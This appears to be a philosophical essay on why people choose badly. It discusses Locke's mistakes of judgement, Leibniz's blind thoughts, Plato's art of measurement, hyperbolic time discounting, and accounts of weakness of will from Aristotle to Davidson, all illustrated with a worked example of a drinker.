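The last mistake on Locke's list is thinking that one can be happy without something that happiness requires. He thinks that few people notice this mistake, though it has great influence. Once people are free of pain, they settle for whatever pleasure is at hand. They may know of a greater good, but it doesn't move them unless they think they need it. They also neglect the means to happiness when these are unpleasant, because it seems preposterous to make oneself unhappy in order to be happy.

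This mistake can lead to a bad choice even when someone is right about everything drinking involves. Imagine a second man who never gets sick from wine, so an evening's drinking really is worth +10 to him. If he stayed sober, he could study for a trade, which would make the evening worth +15 in the long run. He agrees that a trade is a good thing to have, but he is comfortable as he is and gives it no weight. So he drinks, and ends up 5 worse off than he could have been. Leibniz has a more extreme example, a man who devotes his life to throwing peas at pins, trying to skewer every pea. The man would achieve a kind of perfection, but a trivial one compared with everything he had given up for it.

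Locke is not quite consistent about whether such people are happy. He says that anyone who is content is happy, but also that a new desire can disturb people's happiness and show them "that they are not so". Plato would say that they confuse being free of pain with having pleasure. Locke's point doesn't depend on which of them is right, because a contented person can be happy now and still be wrong about what he will need later.

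It is less clear that the man with no trade has misjudged which option is better. He might admit that studying is better and still not be moved to study. Leisinger argues in *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia* that Locke means to allow for such cases, in which biases in favour of present happiness lead people to pursue a pleasure even while they judge that it goes against their own greater good.

### Ignorance and haste

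Locke says we misjudge consequences mainly through ignorance or inadvertency. An ignorant man doesn't know what the wine will do to him, perhaps because he never tried to find out, while an inadvertent man knows but overlooks it. Locke compares judging to balancing an account, where leaving out several sums in haste makes the result as wrong as never having known about them. A man who has been sick after every bottle but doesn't think of it as he pours comes to the same +10 as a man who has never tasted wine. Telling them about the sickness will help only the novice, since the other man already knows and needs to stop and think before he drinks.

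Locke explains why the drinker drinks by saying that a present pleasure or pain usually causes hasty judgement, so people tend to leave out later pleasures and pains. Haste alone wouldn't explain the choice, because a man adding up an account too quickly could leave out sums on either side. A hasty drinker should therefore sometimes forget how much he likes wine and decide not to drink. Locke also mentions laziness, passion and fashion, but doesn't say how each of them works.

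His list is one-sided as a result. In all his examples of misjudged harm, people think it smaller or less likely than it is, but the opposite mistake can also lead to a bad choice. If wine gives a man pleasure worth +10 and a slight headache worth −4, but he expects a sickness worth −16, drinking looks like −6 to him when it is really worth +6, so he stays at home and misses a good evening. Leibniz describes ambitious men and misers who overrate a remote good. They expect great satisfaction from honours and riches but feel little when they get them, because they are already thinking about the next move. Leibniz thinks it is just as well that people can be like this, because we would find it hard to become virtuous if distant things that barely affect the senses could never move us.

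Leibniz also disagrees with Locke about inadvertency, which Locke calls "affected" ignorance. Leibniz takes "affected" to mean wilful, and replies that sometimes we fail to recall something we know when we need it. Jonathan Bennett, who edited this version of the *New Essays*, suggests that Locke was using the word in an old sense, "tainted", so part of the disagreement may be verbal. But Leibniz is right that people can forget things without being careless. He says that a technique for recalling what we know at the right moment would be of prime importance, and that nobody has begun to develop one. A pilot's checklist is a modest example of such a technique.

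### Thinking in words alone

The most original part of Leibniz's reply concerns people who choose badly even though they have overlooked nothing. He observes that people doing algebraic geometry work with symbols and mostly ignore the figures the symbols stand for. He thinks we usually reason with words in the same way, and calls the results "blind thoughts". A man can say and believe that the wine will make him ill without imagining what being ill is like. His words are true, but they have little force against a pleasure he can taste. Leibniz thinks this is how most people talk about God, virtue and happiness. They take someone else's word that these are the greater goods, or they remember having once worked it out.

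Leibniz uses this idea to defend the old axiom that the will pursues the greatest good it can detect. He says that when we prefer the worse option, we sense the good in it, but not the evil in it or the good in the alternative. Suppose the drinker values the pleasure of drinking at 10 and, if asked, would put the sickness at 16, but his faint idea of the sickness affects him only as much as a sickness of 4 would. Drinking is then worth −6 by his own account, but looks like +6 to him when he chooses. Similarly, someone with depression may say that seeing her friends would be good even though it doesn't look good to her.

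It is debatable whether this is still a false judgement. Vargas and Roinila (2023), in *Leibniz's Moral Psychology of an Evil Person*, hold that for Leibniz moral failure always involves one, and Leibniz does describe a false judgement that comes from representing the future too weakly. But he also says that people often act on their impressions without judging whether the future good is preferable, in which case they can hardly have judged falsely.

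Leibniz also has a different view of what distance does. An object looks smaller as it moves away, and at some finite distance it vanishes from sight. He thinks the future can vanish from our minds in the same way, even when it is close, leaving us with only its name. If the drinker gives later pains half their weight, he will stop drinking once the wine makes him twice as sick, since a sickness of 32 would count for 16 and outweigh the pleasure. But if he has only the word "sickness" in mind, making the sickness worse won't deter him.

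Blind thoughts seem to explain why people neglect heaven better than they explain why people drink. Nobody has experienced heaven, and Leibniz suspects that many who say they believe in it are either repeating what they have heard or relying on crude images. But a drinker who had a headache this morning has experienced the harm that drinking does. To explain his behaviour in the same way, Leibniz would have to say that the memory of a headache loses its force within hours. That is possible, but his only evidence for it is his general observation of people.

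Leibniz thinks that thinking in words can still be useful. He says the future can affect us through an image of it, or through a settled habit of following the mere name, since people feel uneasy when they break a rule they have long kept. He therefore recommends an education that makes true goods and evils as vivid as possible. He advises adults who missed it to make rules for themselves when they are in a good frame of mind, and to keep to them later, when they remember the reasons only as words. A drinker with a firm rule against wine on weekdays only has to remember that it is a weekday, and doesn't have to picture the headache.

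## Why do near goods look larger than remote ones?

A man who knows exactly how ill wine will make him can still drink it if the sickness matters less to him because it won't come until tomorrow. Locke compares this to a mistake of sight, in which people take a near object to be bigger than a larger one farther away. In Plato's *Protagoras*, written two thousand years earlier, Socrates uses the same comparison to propose a cure, an art of measuring pleasures and pains.

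### Plato's art of measurement

The passage (356a–357e) belongs to an argument that nobody is really overcome by pleasure. Socrates supposes that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. Food, drink and sex are then bad only when they lead to things like disease and poverty, and surgery is good, though painful, because of the health that follows. He imagines someone objecting that pleasure now is very different from pleasure or pain later, and replies that they can differ only in the amount of pleasure or pain. A person choosing should act like a practised weigher, putting near and remote pleasures and pains on the same scales and doing whatever brings more pleasure than pain.

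On those scales the drinker has 10 against 16, so he should stay sober. Socrates explains why people get such an easy comparison wrong. Things of the same size look larger up close than far away, and sounds of equal strength seem louder. If living well depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones, people who relied on what Socrates calls "the power of appearance" would keep changing their minds and regretting their choices. An art of measurement would take away that power by showing them the true sizes, and he thinks people need the same kind of knowledge about pleasure and pain.

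Socrates doesn't explain how the art of measurement would work, and leaves that for another time. This is a large gap, because pleasures can't be measured with a ruler. Obdrzalek (2023), in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras*, points out that someone comparing a near tree with a distant one can see both, whereas someone deciding what to do is comparing pleasures that don't exist yet and can only imagine them. She suggests that the art would have to put him in the same position towards both pleasures, as we might compare the sizes of two horses by standing them side by side. The near pleasure might still look bigger, just as an oar in water still looks bent, but he would no longer believe that it was bigger.

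The principle behind the scales is now called temporal neutrality. O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, defines it as the claim that the timing of a benefit or harm in a person's life should make no difference to how much it matters. She thinks Socrates argues for this and doesn't just assume it, because he shows that our view of a pleasure's value changes with our position in time. But the comparison with sight shows only that people who misjudge the size of remote pleasures should correct their estimates. It doesn't show that size is all they should care about. O'Reilly describes someone at a desk who craves something sweet and isn't satisfied by the promise of dessert after dinner, because she wants the sweet now. Socrates has to say that getting it now adds nothing to its value.

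### Why should nearness distort anything?

Around 1970, psychologists at Stanford offered small children a choice between one marshmallow at once and two if they could wait fifteen minutes. Only about a third waited. On the traditional reading of *Protagoras*, a child who gives in mistakenly believes at that moment that one marshmallow now will give her more pleasure than two later. Obdrzalek finds this reading odd, since the children hid their heads in their arms and pounded the floor with their feet as they tried to wait. They seem to have known that waiting would bring them more pleasure.

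Several scholars have concluded that Socrates must have had something besides miscalculation in mind. Daniel Devereux observes that a near object takes up more of the visual field, which explains why we may overestimate its size. The only similar factor he can find in the case of pleasure is desire, so he thinks a non-rational desire for the near pleasure makes us overrate it. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith agree. They describe a man who has just eaten an enormous meal and turns down a chocolate tart for the sake of his health, then changes his mind a little later. They think only a new desire could explain the change, because he has learned nothing new. Obdrzalek replies that the man has learned he is no longer too full to enjoy the tart.

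Her main objection is that desire gives us two things to explain instead of one: why people want a near pleasure more than an equal remote one, and why wanting it more makes them expect more from it. The second seems harder to explain, because a hungry man can badly want the tart in front of him without believing that it will taste better than tomorrow's. Rachel Singpurwalla avoids this difficulty by treating the desire itself as a belief, based on appearances, that the near pleasure is better. But then the desire can't explain why the pleasure looks better, because wanting it is no longer separate from its looking better.

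Obdrzalek proposes that we imagine near events in more detail. The detail gives us a foretaste of the pleasure, and we use the strength of the foretaste to predict how great the pleasure will be. In a later version of the marshmallow experiment, children who thought of pretzels as crunchy and salty gave in sooner than children who thought of them as long and brown. Obdrzalek admits that Plato never says we picture near pleasures more vividly, and claims only that he could have said so. Her proposal is close to Leibniz's idea that people often think of the future in words alone, but she also explains how a weak image leads us to misjudge the pleasure.

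The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that vividness explains only some of our preference for the near. To test this, researchers could ask people to imagine two pains in equal detail, without knowing when either will come, and rank them. If people changed their ranking on learning that the lesser pain was due today and the greater one next month, vividness couldn't be the whole explanation.

Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage*, thinks that the two sides of the choice differ in kind. People can see that a drink will be pleasant, but they have to work out that it will make them ill, or why wealth is worth having. Most people value health and wealth without having asked what they are for, so their commitment gives way when an obvious pleasure is available. On this reading, the art of measurement is less about precision than about telling illusion from reality, so that people don't mistake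 a small good for a large one because it is closer.

Storey's account fits someone who risks his health for a rich meal. It explains the marshmallow case less well, because the later reward there is just more of the same. Obdrzalek also objects that Socrates calls the art of measurement a study of relative excess and deficiency, which sounds like comparing amounts, and that Socrates's imagined opponents have already agreed that health is good only for the pleasure it brings. Still, few real temptations are a choice between less and more of the same thing, so Storey may be right about how most people go wrong.

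### Locke's unequal measures

Locke blames the distortion on our narrow minds. He thinks present pain fills them even more easily than pleasure does. A little pain spoils all our pleasure, and people in pain cry out that anything would be better than what they are suffering now. He adds that going without a pleasure within reach is itself a pain, often a great one, so a temptation can drive out thoughts of the future just as pain does.

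This last point affects the drinker's sum as well as his judgement. If an evening of wanting wine is unpleasant, staying sober is worth less than 0. Suppose it is worth −3. Drinking is worth −6, so he still does better to stay sober, but by a smaller margin. If the craving made staying sober worth less than −6, he would be right to drink, so Locke can call him mistaken only if the craving is milder than that.

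Locke also tries to prove that giving the future less weight is an error, whatever a person enjoys. He says that what is future "will certainly come to be present". It will then be just as near and appear at its full size, and the person will see that he had judged it "by unequal measures". Locke therefore advises thinking of a future pain as if it were present. A more exact account of how preferences change as a date gets closer will help in judging whether his argument proves a mistake.

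### Two ways of discounting

Discounting means giving a good or evil less weight the later it comes. Let D(t) be the weight someone gives to a reward t days away, so that a reward of 100 in t days looks to him like 100 × D(t). An exponential discounter takes off the same fraction for each day of delay. If that fraction is a fifth, D(t) = 0.8ᵗ. A hyperbolic discounter takes off a large fraction for the first days and a smaller one for each day after that. The simplest formula for this is D(t) = 1/(1 + t). Under this formula, the first day of delay halves the value of a reward, but delaying it from the tenth day to the eleventh takes off only a twelfth.

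Suppose each of them can have either 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later. The table gives the value of each reward as the first day approaches.

| When he considers the choice | Hyperbolic: 50 or 100 | Exponential: 50 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 4.5 or 7.1 | 5.4 or 5.5 |
| Five days before | 8.3 or 11.1 | 16.4 or 16.8 |
| Two days before | 16.7 or 16.7 | 32.0 or 32.8 |
| On the day | 50 or 25 | 50 or 51.2 |

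The exponential discounter always prefers to wait for the 100. The hyperbolic discounter also plans to wait at first, but is undecided two days before the 50 becomes available and takes the 50 on the day. Economists call this switch a preference reversal.

The larger reward is twice the size of the smaller one and comes three days later. When the smaller reward is t days away, a discounter therefore prefers the larger one if the ratio of their weights, D(t + 3)/D(t), is more than one-half. For the exponential discounter, this ratio is 0.8ᵗ⁺³/0.8ᵗ = 0.8³ = 0.512 whatever t is, so he always prefers the larger reward. For the hyperbolic discounter, it is (1 + t)/(4 + t), which falls from 11/14 ten days ahead to 1/4 on the day. It equals one-half when t is 2, so he prefers the larger reward only when the smaller one is more than two days away.

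Exponential discounters can be very impatient, but they don't change their minds as rewards get closer. To someone with a discount factor of 0.7 a day, 100 in three days looks like 34.3 today, so he prefers 50 today. He would have had the same preference between the two rewards ten days earlier. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz proved more generally that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, only exponential discounters can count on still wanting to carry out their plans. Everyone else must expect to abandon some plans, unless they bind themselves in advance or plan around their later preferences. The psychiatrist George Ainslie later argued that people and animals discount hyperbolically, and that this is why we so often give in to temptations we had resolved to resist.

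Plato's comparison with sight also leads to a hyperbola, because how tall a building looks is roughly its height divided by its distance. A 50-metre building 100 metres away looks twice as tall as a 100-metre building 400 metres away. If the viewer walks back a kilometre, the distances become 1,100 and 1,400 metres, and the 100-metre building looks taller. In units of 100 metres, these are the same calculations as in the first and last rows of the table. So if time affected how large pleasures look exactly as distance affects how large objects look, people would change their minds as the nearer pleasure approached, as Socrates says they do.

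The drinker's case works the same way. Suppose the wine's true size as a good is 10, and the sickness, which comes eight hours later, has a true size of 16 as an evil. He could know both sizes all along and still drink if he divides the value of anything h hours away by 1 + h/8. At the table, the wine is worth 10 to him and the sickness counts for 16/2 = 8, so he drinks. A day earlier, the wine was worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the sickness counted for 16/5 = 3.2, so he would have resolved to stay sober.

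### How often do people reverse their preferences?

Ainslie's evidence began with animals. Obdrzalek reports that pigeons choose a little grain soon over more grain later, but only when the smaller amount is about to arrive. If both amounts are some way off, they choose the larger. People behave similarly when choosing between a short break from an unpleasant noise and a longer one later.

Much of the evidence about people comes from questions about money. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which correspond to yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. An exponential discounter would have the same rate each time. The answers show that Thaler's subjects discounted more steeply over short delays.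 Concluding that they would also change their minds as a payment came closer requires a further assumption, because they answered all the questions on one occasion.

Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and Mara Airoldi tested that assumption in *Four Days Later in Cincinnati* (2012). Several weeks in advance, they had people choose between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one, and then asked them again just before the smaller sum was due. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that most people who change their minds will switch to the smaller sum, but those who did were as likely to switch to the larger one.

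Money may be a poor test, since hardly anyone enjoys a payment at the moment it arrives, and people who need cash sooner can often borrow. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had students divide tedious tasks between an earlier and a later date. When the earlier date came, the students put off more of the work than they had planned to. They were much less inconsistent in their choices about money. The drinker's choice is more like the students' choices about work, because he will feel the pleasure and the sickness as they happen.

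*Complexity and Time* (2023), by Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea, reports the same hyperbolic pattern in valuations that involve no delay. Subjects had to value a sum that shrank by a fixed percentage several times over but which they would receive immediately. Apparently people find it hard to work out repeated percentages, and some of what looks like impatience is bad arithmetic. This makes the traditional reading of *Protagoras* a little less strange, though bad arithmetic doesn't explain the behaviour of pigeons, or of a man with a drink in front of him, since neither is working out percentages.

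Reversals seem to happen, especially with things that people feel immediately, but the evidence doesn't support a single curve for everyone or settle what the people who reverse are getting wrong. In one study that Obdrzalek cites, by Karim Kassam and colleagues (2008), subjects predicted that they would be happier at the moment of getting $20 if they got it now than if they got it later. They were misjudging the size of the later pleasure, as Socrates says, and not just caring less about it.

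### Discounting because the future is uncertain

Risk can make it reasonable to prefer an earlier reward, even for someone who isn't impatient. Suppose an offer of 100, due in three days, has a 20 percent chance of falling through each day. The chance that it lasts is 0.8³, so it is worth 51.2 on average, the same as it was worth to the exponential discounter in the table. If the daily risk is 30 percent, the offer is worth only 34.3, and anyone who takes 50 at once is choosing well, though to an observer he looks the same as someone who doesn't care about the future.

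Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after accounting for such risks. Locke's drinker can't appeal to these risks, since his sickness is sure to follow. But Locke does mention another kind of uncertainty, about our own tastes. People have often found that things they once enjoyed have become bland or sickening, so they wonder whether a future pleasure will be as good as they have heard. Locke says this is a false way of judging the happiness of heaven, which God will have suited to everyone. Such doubt can be sensible when the pleasures are ordinary ones.

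The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty can even produce a hyperbola, when someone knows that the daily risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is. They have to average over all the risks they think possible, and for one natural spread of guesses, the chance that a reward survives t days is exactly 1/(1 + t). On the day they hear of the offer, they put the chance of getting 100 in three days at only one in four, so they take 50 instead.

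But this person wouldn't abandon a plan to wait. If both rewards face the same risk and are still on offer after ten days, he has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that the larger one lasts three more days is now 11/14, so it is worth about 79, and he waits as he had intended. Such uncertainty can therefore explain answers like those Thaler collected on a single occasion, but not why someone who knows exactly what wine does to him resolves on Monday to stay sober on Tuesday, and then drinks.

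### Is it a mistake to prefer what is near?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that pure time preference is irrational even in someone who cares only about himself. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he says that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allows that we may prefer a present good because it is more certain, or a later one because we will be better able to enjoy it, but he takes it to be self-evident that the date alone gives no reason to prefer either. For example, if a dental procedure would hurt twice as much next week as today, it would be strange for a patient to wait just because next week is later.

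Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) and blamed it on weakness of imagination. He was asking how much a nation should save, so many of the later enjoyments would belong to people not yet born. Discounting them raises a question of fairness that doesn't arise when a person discounts their own future pain. Ramsey was less strict about his own outlook. Three years earlier, he had told friends that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as space, and that although everything will eventually die, "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing."

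Defenders of time preference can appeal to David Hume, who held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. Parfit gives them a better argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), directed at people who think reason requires each of us to pursue our own interests. Such people say that I may care more about my own pain than about a stranger's equal pain. Parfit asks why, if it can matter who feels a pain, it can't also matter when they feel it. The usual reply is that a stranger who gives something up for me gets nothing in return, whereas a person who gives up a pleasure today for a greater one tomorrow is repaid. That difference is real, but someone who cares mostly about today may not think tomorrow's repayment is enough.

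Parfit also suggests that we may reasonably care less about our distant future, because we will then share fewer memories, intentions and character traits with the person we are now. This might justify a man of twenty in saving little for his eighties, but it doesn't justify the choice of the drinker, who will be practically the same person in eight hours.

Few people are neutral about time. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or is about to have one hour of it today. He hopes he had the ten hours yesterday, though that would mean more pain in his life as a whole, and most people would hope the same. Anyone who thinks the date of a pain can never matter must call this hope a mistake too.

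This is a problem for Locke's argument, which relies on how things look when the future arrives. The next morning, the drinker's headache is present and his pleasure is over. By Locke's own account, present pain crowds out everything else, and Parfit's example suggests that we care little about what is past. The drinker's morning regret is therefore no more impartial than his enthusiasm the night before. A fairer test would be to ask him to compare the wine and the sickness when both are far in the future or far in the past.

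Whether Locke has found a mistake also depends on why the man drank. If he underestimated the sickness, he was wrong, and he finds that out in the morning. But if he expected all 16 and gave it half its weight, he learns nothing new when he wakes. Locke overlooks this possibility because he assumes that anyone who prefers the present pleasure must think it is the greater one. Without that assumption, he has shown only that the man's preference will change, not that it was wrong when he had it.

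A hyperbolic discounter can still be criticised by his own standards. The day before he drinks, when neither the wine nor the sickness is close, he wants to stay sober, and the day after, he wishes he had. His preference shifts to drinking only while the wine is within reach. This gives him good reason to distrust that preference, though it doesn't prove it wrong, much as he would distrust his impression that the smaller of two buildings was taller if he were standing at its foot.

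An exponential discounter is harder to argue with. Suppose a drinker halves the value of things for every eight hours of delay. At the table he values the pleasure of the wine at 10 and avoiding the headache at 8, so he drinks. A day earlier the values were 1.25 and 1, so he would have made the same choice and has no earlier resolution to break. He also knows how ill he will be. To show that he chooses badly, Locke would need Sidgwick's principle that a pain matters equally whenever it comes. The principle is plausible, especially over a few hours, but the drinker can reject it without being wrong about how the wine will feel or how much his head will ache.

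## Can someone see the better course and take the worse?

A man values drinking at −6 and staying sober at 0. He is right about both and gives tomorrow's sickness its full weight, but he drinks anyway. If this can happen, false judgement doesn't explain every bad choice. This would be weakness of will, or akrasia. The judgement a weak-willed person acts against doesn't have to be correct. A man who wrongly believes that wine will make him ill, and drinks it anyway, is still weak-willed.

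### Overcome by pleasure

Most people, Socrates says in Plato's *Protagoras* (352b–355e), believe in weakness of will. They think someone can know what is best, and be able to do it, but do something else because pleasure, anger or fear has got the better of him, as if knowledge were a slave that other things could drag around. Socrates finds this absurd, at least in people who measure good and bad by pleasure and pain. He argues roughly as follows:

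1. Pleasure and the good are the same thing, and so are pain and the bad.
2. Most people say that a man does what he knows is bad because he is "overcome by pleasure".
3. By the first premise, they are saying that he does what he knows is bad because he is overcome by good.
4. The good in the act must be worth less than the bad, or he would not have made a mistake.
5. It can be worth less only by being smaller in amount.
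6. So being overcome by pleasure means taking more bad in exchange for less good.

For the drinker, this means accepting 16 units of pain for 10 units of pleasure. That is foolish but not obviously absurd, and it seems to be what most people think he does.

Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, compares several explanations of why it is absurd to say that people knowingly choose the worse course because pleasure overcomes them. Dyson thought the phrase "overcome by good" was silly. Wolfsdorf replies that it can make sense, as when Alcibiades is tempted to betray Athens to Sparta but is overcome by loyalty. He argues instead that the popular account contradicts itself. It implies that the act has more good in it than bad, because the good overcomes the bad, but also more bad than good, because choosing it was a mistake.

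This argument works only if "overcome" means "outweigh", and an opponent can deny that it does. When people say that pleasure overcame someone, they usually mean that it influenced him more than his knowledge did, not that it was worth more. A pleasure can have that influence even when it is worth less than the alternative.

Gregory Vlastos and Gerasimos Santas instead take the popular account to describe a psychological impossibility. On Vlastos's reading, nobody would knowingly take the smaller of two goods. On Santas's, the account conflicts with the principle that people always seek the most pleasure they can get. Either principle would rule out the weak-willed drinker, but most people reject both when they say that pleasure overcame him. Socrates states a similar principle, that nobody willingly does what is bad, only after he has finished with the popular account (358b–d). If his argument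 needs such a principle from the start, he has assumed the point in dispute.

An opponent can also reject the first premise. If health is good independently of pleasure, then "good" can't simply replace "pleasure", and the man who drinks isn't giving up more of something for less of the same thing. This removes what made the exchange look so stupid, though it doesn't prove that weakness of will exists.

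### Aristotle on knowledge that fails

Aristotle complains in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VII.2) that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with what we observe. A chapter later, he half agrees with it, saying that the weak-willed person is in a way ignorant. This is puzzling because elsewhere he describes weakness as a struggle, comparing it to paralysis, in which a man decides to move his limbs to the right and they go to the left. Someone who struggles against a desire seems to know that something is wrong with it.

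Moss tries to reconcile the two descriptions, starting from *De Anima* (III.10). For example, a woman who has already eaten two pieces of cake may judge with her intellect that a third would be bad for her, and so wish to leave it. But the cake still appears good to her *phantasia*, or imagination, a capacity for receiving appearances that people share with other animals, and this appearance gives her an appetite for it. Aristotle compares such conflicts to the way the sun looks a foot wide even to someone who believes it is larger than the inhabited earth. A person with self-control can have the same conflict and still leave the cake alone.

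Moss thinks Aristotle needs something more to explain why the woman eats it, because nobody acts on an appearance she knows to be false. We would be baffled by someone who said she knew the marks on her wall were cracks, but was swatting them because they looked like animals. In his work on dreams, Aristotle says feverish people see animals in the lines on a wall. They realise the animals aren't real if the fever is mild, but if it is severe they don't, and may move in response to them.

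Aristotle thinks that appetites also affect the body, and Moss takes a strong appetite to impair the intellect much as a fever does. The woman first judges that she should leave the cake, and struggles against her appetite. Then the appetite grows until she can no longer contradict the appearance, and she eats. She never comes to believe that the third piece is good for her. She only loses her true judgement, and gets it back when the appetite passes, as a sleeper does on waking. Meanwhile, she may go on saying that she shouldn't eat it, but only as a drunk man can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles.

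Other scholars understand the ignorance differently. W. D. Ross thought that Aristotle's explanation left out the struggle, because it described someone who had never noticed, or had already stopped noticing, that her rule applied to the food in front of her. Sarah Broadie holds that Aristotle uses "ignorance" only as a name for the failure to do what one judges best, not as an explanation of it. For John McDowell and David Wiggins, the weak-willed person's knowledge has never become fully part of her character or her idea of a good life. Moss's best evidence against them is Aristotle's remark that we must ask students of nature how the ignorance ends, which makes sense if the ignorance is a bodily condition like drunkenness but would be odd advice if it were a defect of character.

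Moss's reading also has difficulties. Aristotle's chapter on weakness hardly mentions *phantasia*. It also describes the weak-willed person as reasoning that everything sweet is pleasant and that this is sweet, which she could hardly do if appetite had shut down her intellect. Moss answers that the damage may be partial, or that *phantasia* may carry on alone once a belief has prompted it, just as a child who hears his father mention cake can go and find it after the father has fallen asleep. Bonasio, who denies that pleasure is the apparent good for Aristotle, would also question Moss's premise that appetite follows whatever looks pleasant and therefore good.

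The comparison with visual illusions may also be too weak to support Moss's argument. Cracks that look like animals make someone want to swat them only if she already dislikes animals, whereas when a cake looks good to her, she also has an appetite for it. That appetite might be strong enough to make her eat the cake even if she knows perfectly well that it isn't good. Moss grants that this is possible and suggests that Aristotle either overlooked it or had reasons to reject it.

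People can also be weak-willed while calm. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin describes taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when there was only one for each person. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the food or lose control of himself. Moss accepts that Aristotle's account doesn't cover cases like this, and says Aristotle was explaining what happens to someone overcome by a strong passion.

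### Locke's second thoughts

In the first edition of the *Essay*, Locke held that the greater good in view determines the will. His friend William Molyneux objected in 1692 that this seemed to make all sin a failure of understanding, and that it was harsh to damn a man for understanding no better than he does. Locke rewrote much of the chapter for the second edition (1694). He told Molyneux that he had come to his new view after noticing that he had mistakenly written "things" for "actions".

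Walsh (2010), in *'Things' for 'Actions'*, explains how such a small correction could matter. Locke had written that when someone considers a "thing" in his power, he can't avoid willing either to do it or not to do it. If an act of will counts as such a thing, he must also will whether to will, and so on. Changing "thing" to "action" blocks this regress. Walsh suggests that while making the change, Locke noticed that he had left the mind with nothing to do except have preferences and follow them.

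In the new version, the will usually follows the most pressing uneasiness, which is the discomfort of wanting something. Locke says that a good can't move a man until he is uneasy without it, even if he admits that it is the greater good. This would explain why a comfortable man can admit that a trade is worth having but never study for one. Locke also argues that if the greater good in view determined the will, anyone who had once thought heaven possible would pursue nothing else, yet believers spend most of their time on trifles.

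Locke adds that an absent good can't affect a person, because nothing can act where it isn't. This is a weaker argument, since the idea of a future good can be in someone's mind today. He sees the objection and replies that the idea moves nobody until it raises a desire, but this assumes what he was trying to prove.

Locke's main example is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and his money. He admits that both are far greater goods than a glass of wine and his friends' idle talk, and when he isn't drinking he resolves to give it up. But at the usual hour he misses his companions and his wine, and he goes to the tavern, promising himself that this is the last time. Each visit strengthens the habit. Locke applies to the drunkard Medea's line in Ovid, that she sees the better course and approves of it but follows the worse.

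Suppose that at eight in the evening the drunkard's discomfort at not drinking is 7 and his discomfort about his health is 3. He will go to the tavern however highly he values his health, because his choice depends on his discomfort and not on V̂. This is a large concession for someone who explains bad choices by false judgement.

### Does the drunkard follow his judgement?

Locke seems to take the concession back in section 49 of the same chapter, where he says that a man's will follows his own judgement "in every determination". He argues that denying this means saying that the man acts for an end he does not want at the time he acts for it. If the man prefers the tavern in his present thoughts, "it is plain he then thinks better of it".

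If Leisinger is right that Locke allows for weakness of will, section 49 looks like an overstatement. Walsh argues the opposite in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*. She attributes to Locke an "indirect intellectualism", according to which knowledge moves the will only by changing what we are uneasy about, but enough knowledge will always change our uneasiness in the right direction. The drunkard can say that sobriety is better, but he doesn't feel it, and Walsh takes this as a sign that he hasn't examined the matter properly.

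Walsh can point to Locke's claim that due consideration raises our desire for a good in proportion to its value. But Locke also says that the drunkard's trouble "is not want of viewing the greater good". Walsh's reading is also hard to test, because whenever someone appears to see the better course and take the worse, she can reply that he hasn't thought about it enough.

A simpler way to reconcile the passages would be to distinguish the greater good from the best thing to do next. Locke says nobody can be happy while in pain, so removing the pain is the first step towards happiness. The drunkard might therefore judge that health is the greater good, but that he must deal with his thirst first. His will would follow his judgement about what to do next, and that judgement would be false. This reading fits section 49 better than it fits the drunkard, because when he promises that this is the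 last time he will act against those greater goods, he seems to know that he is acting against them now.

Donald Davidson faced a similar conflict in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). He held that if someone judges it better to do x than y, he wants to do x more. He also held that if someone wants to do x more than y and believes he is free to do either, he will do x if he intentionally does either of them. These principles seem to imply that nobody intentionally takes the option he judges worse, but Davidson was sure that people do.

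Davidson's solution is to distinguish two judgements the drinker can make. The first is that staying sober is better, all things considered. This judgement is conditional, because it is about which option his reasons support when he takes them together. The second is simply that drinking is better, which is unconditional and is the kind of judgement people act on. The drinker can make both without contradicting himself, just as a man can believe that all his evidence makes rain likely and still conclude that it will stay dry. But both men are being unreasonable, the drinker because he breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all the available reasons.

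On this account, the drinker ends up with a false judgement, but nothing on Locke's list of mistakes explains it. He has put the right values on the pleasure and the sickness and added them up correctly, but he hasn't accepted the total. Davidson thinks this can happen without any strong pleasure or passion. He describes a man who remembers in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. The man decides that, on the whole, he would do better to stay there and rest, but he feels he ought to brush them and gets up.

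Davidson's account still rules out acting against an unconditional judgement, which is hard to believe. Someone lighting a cigarette can think "I shouldn't be doing this" and mean it, without any thought of what his reasons support on balance. Davidson would have to say that the smoker hasn't really concluded that he shouldn't smoke. But the only evidence for this may be that he lights the cigarette, and Socrates could have said the same about anyone who claimed to be overcome by pleasure.

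### Stopping to think, and learning to like it

Locke says that the most pressing uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always", because people can usually hold off acting on a desire while they examine its object and compare it with others. He compares this to stopping to consult a guide when we aren't sure of the way. He doesn't think we lose any freedom by having to follow the guide's advice. A man who sees a blow coming would be no better off if he were indifferent to whether he raised his hand to protect his eyes.

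Because people have the power to suspend, Locke also holds them answerable for choosing in haste, even when they sincerely think they are choosing well. He says that such a person has given himself false measures of good and evil and must answer for what he later does based on them, just as a man who has spoiled his own palate must answer for the sickness that follows.

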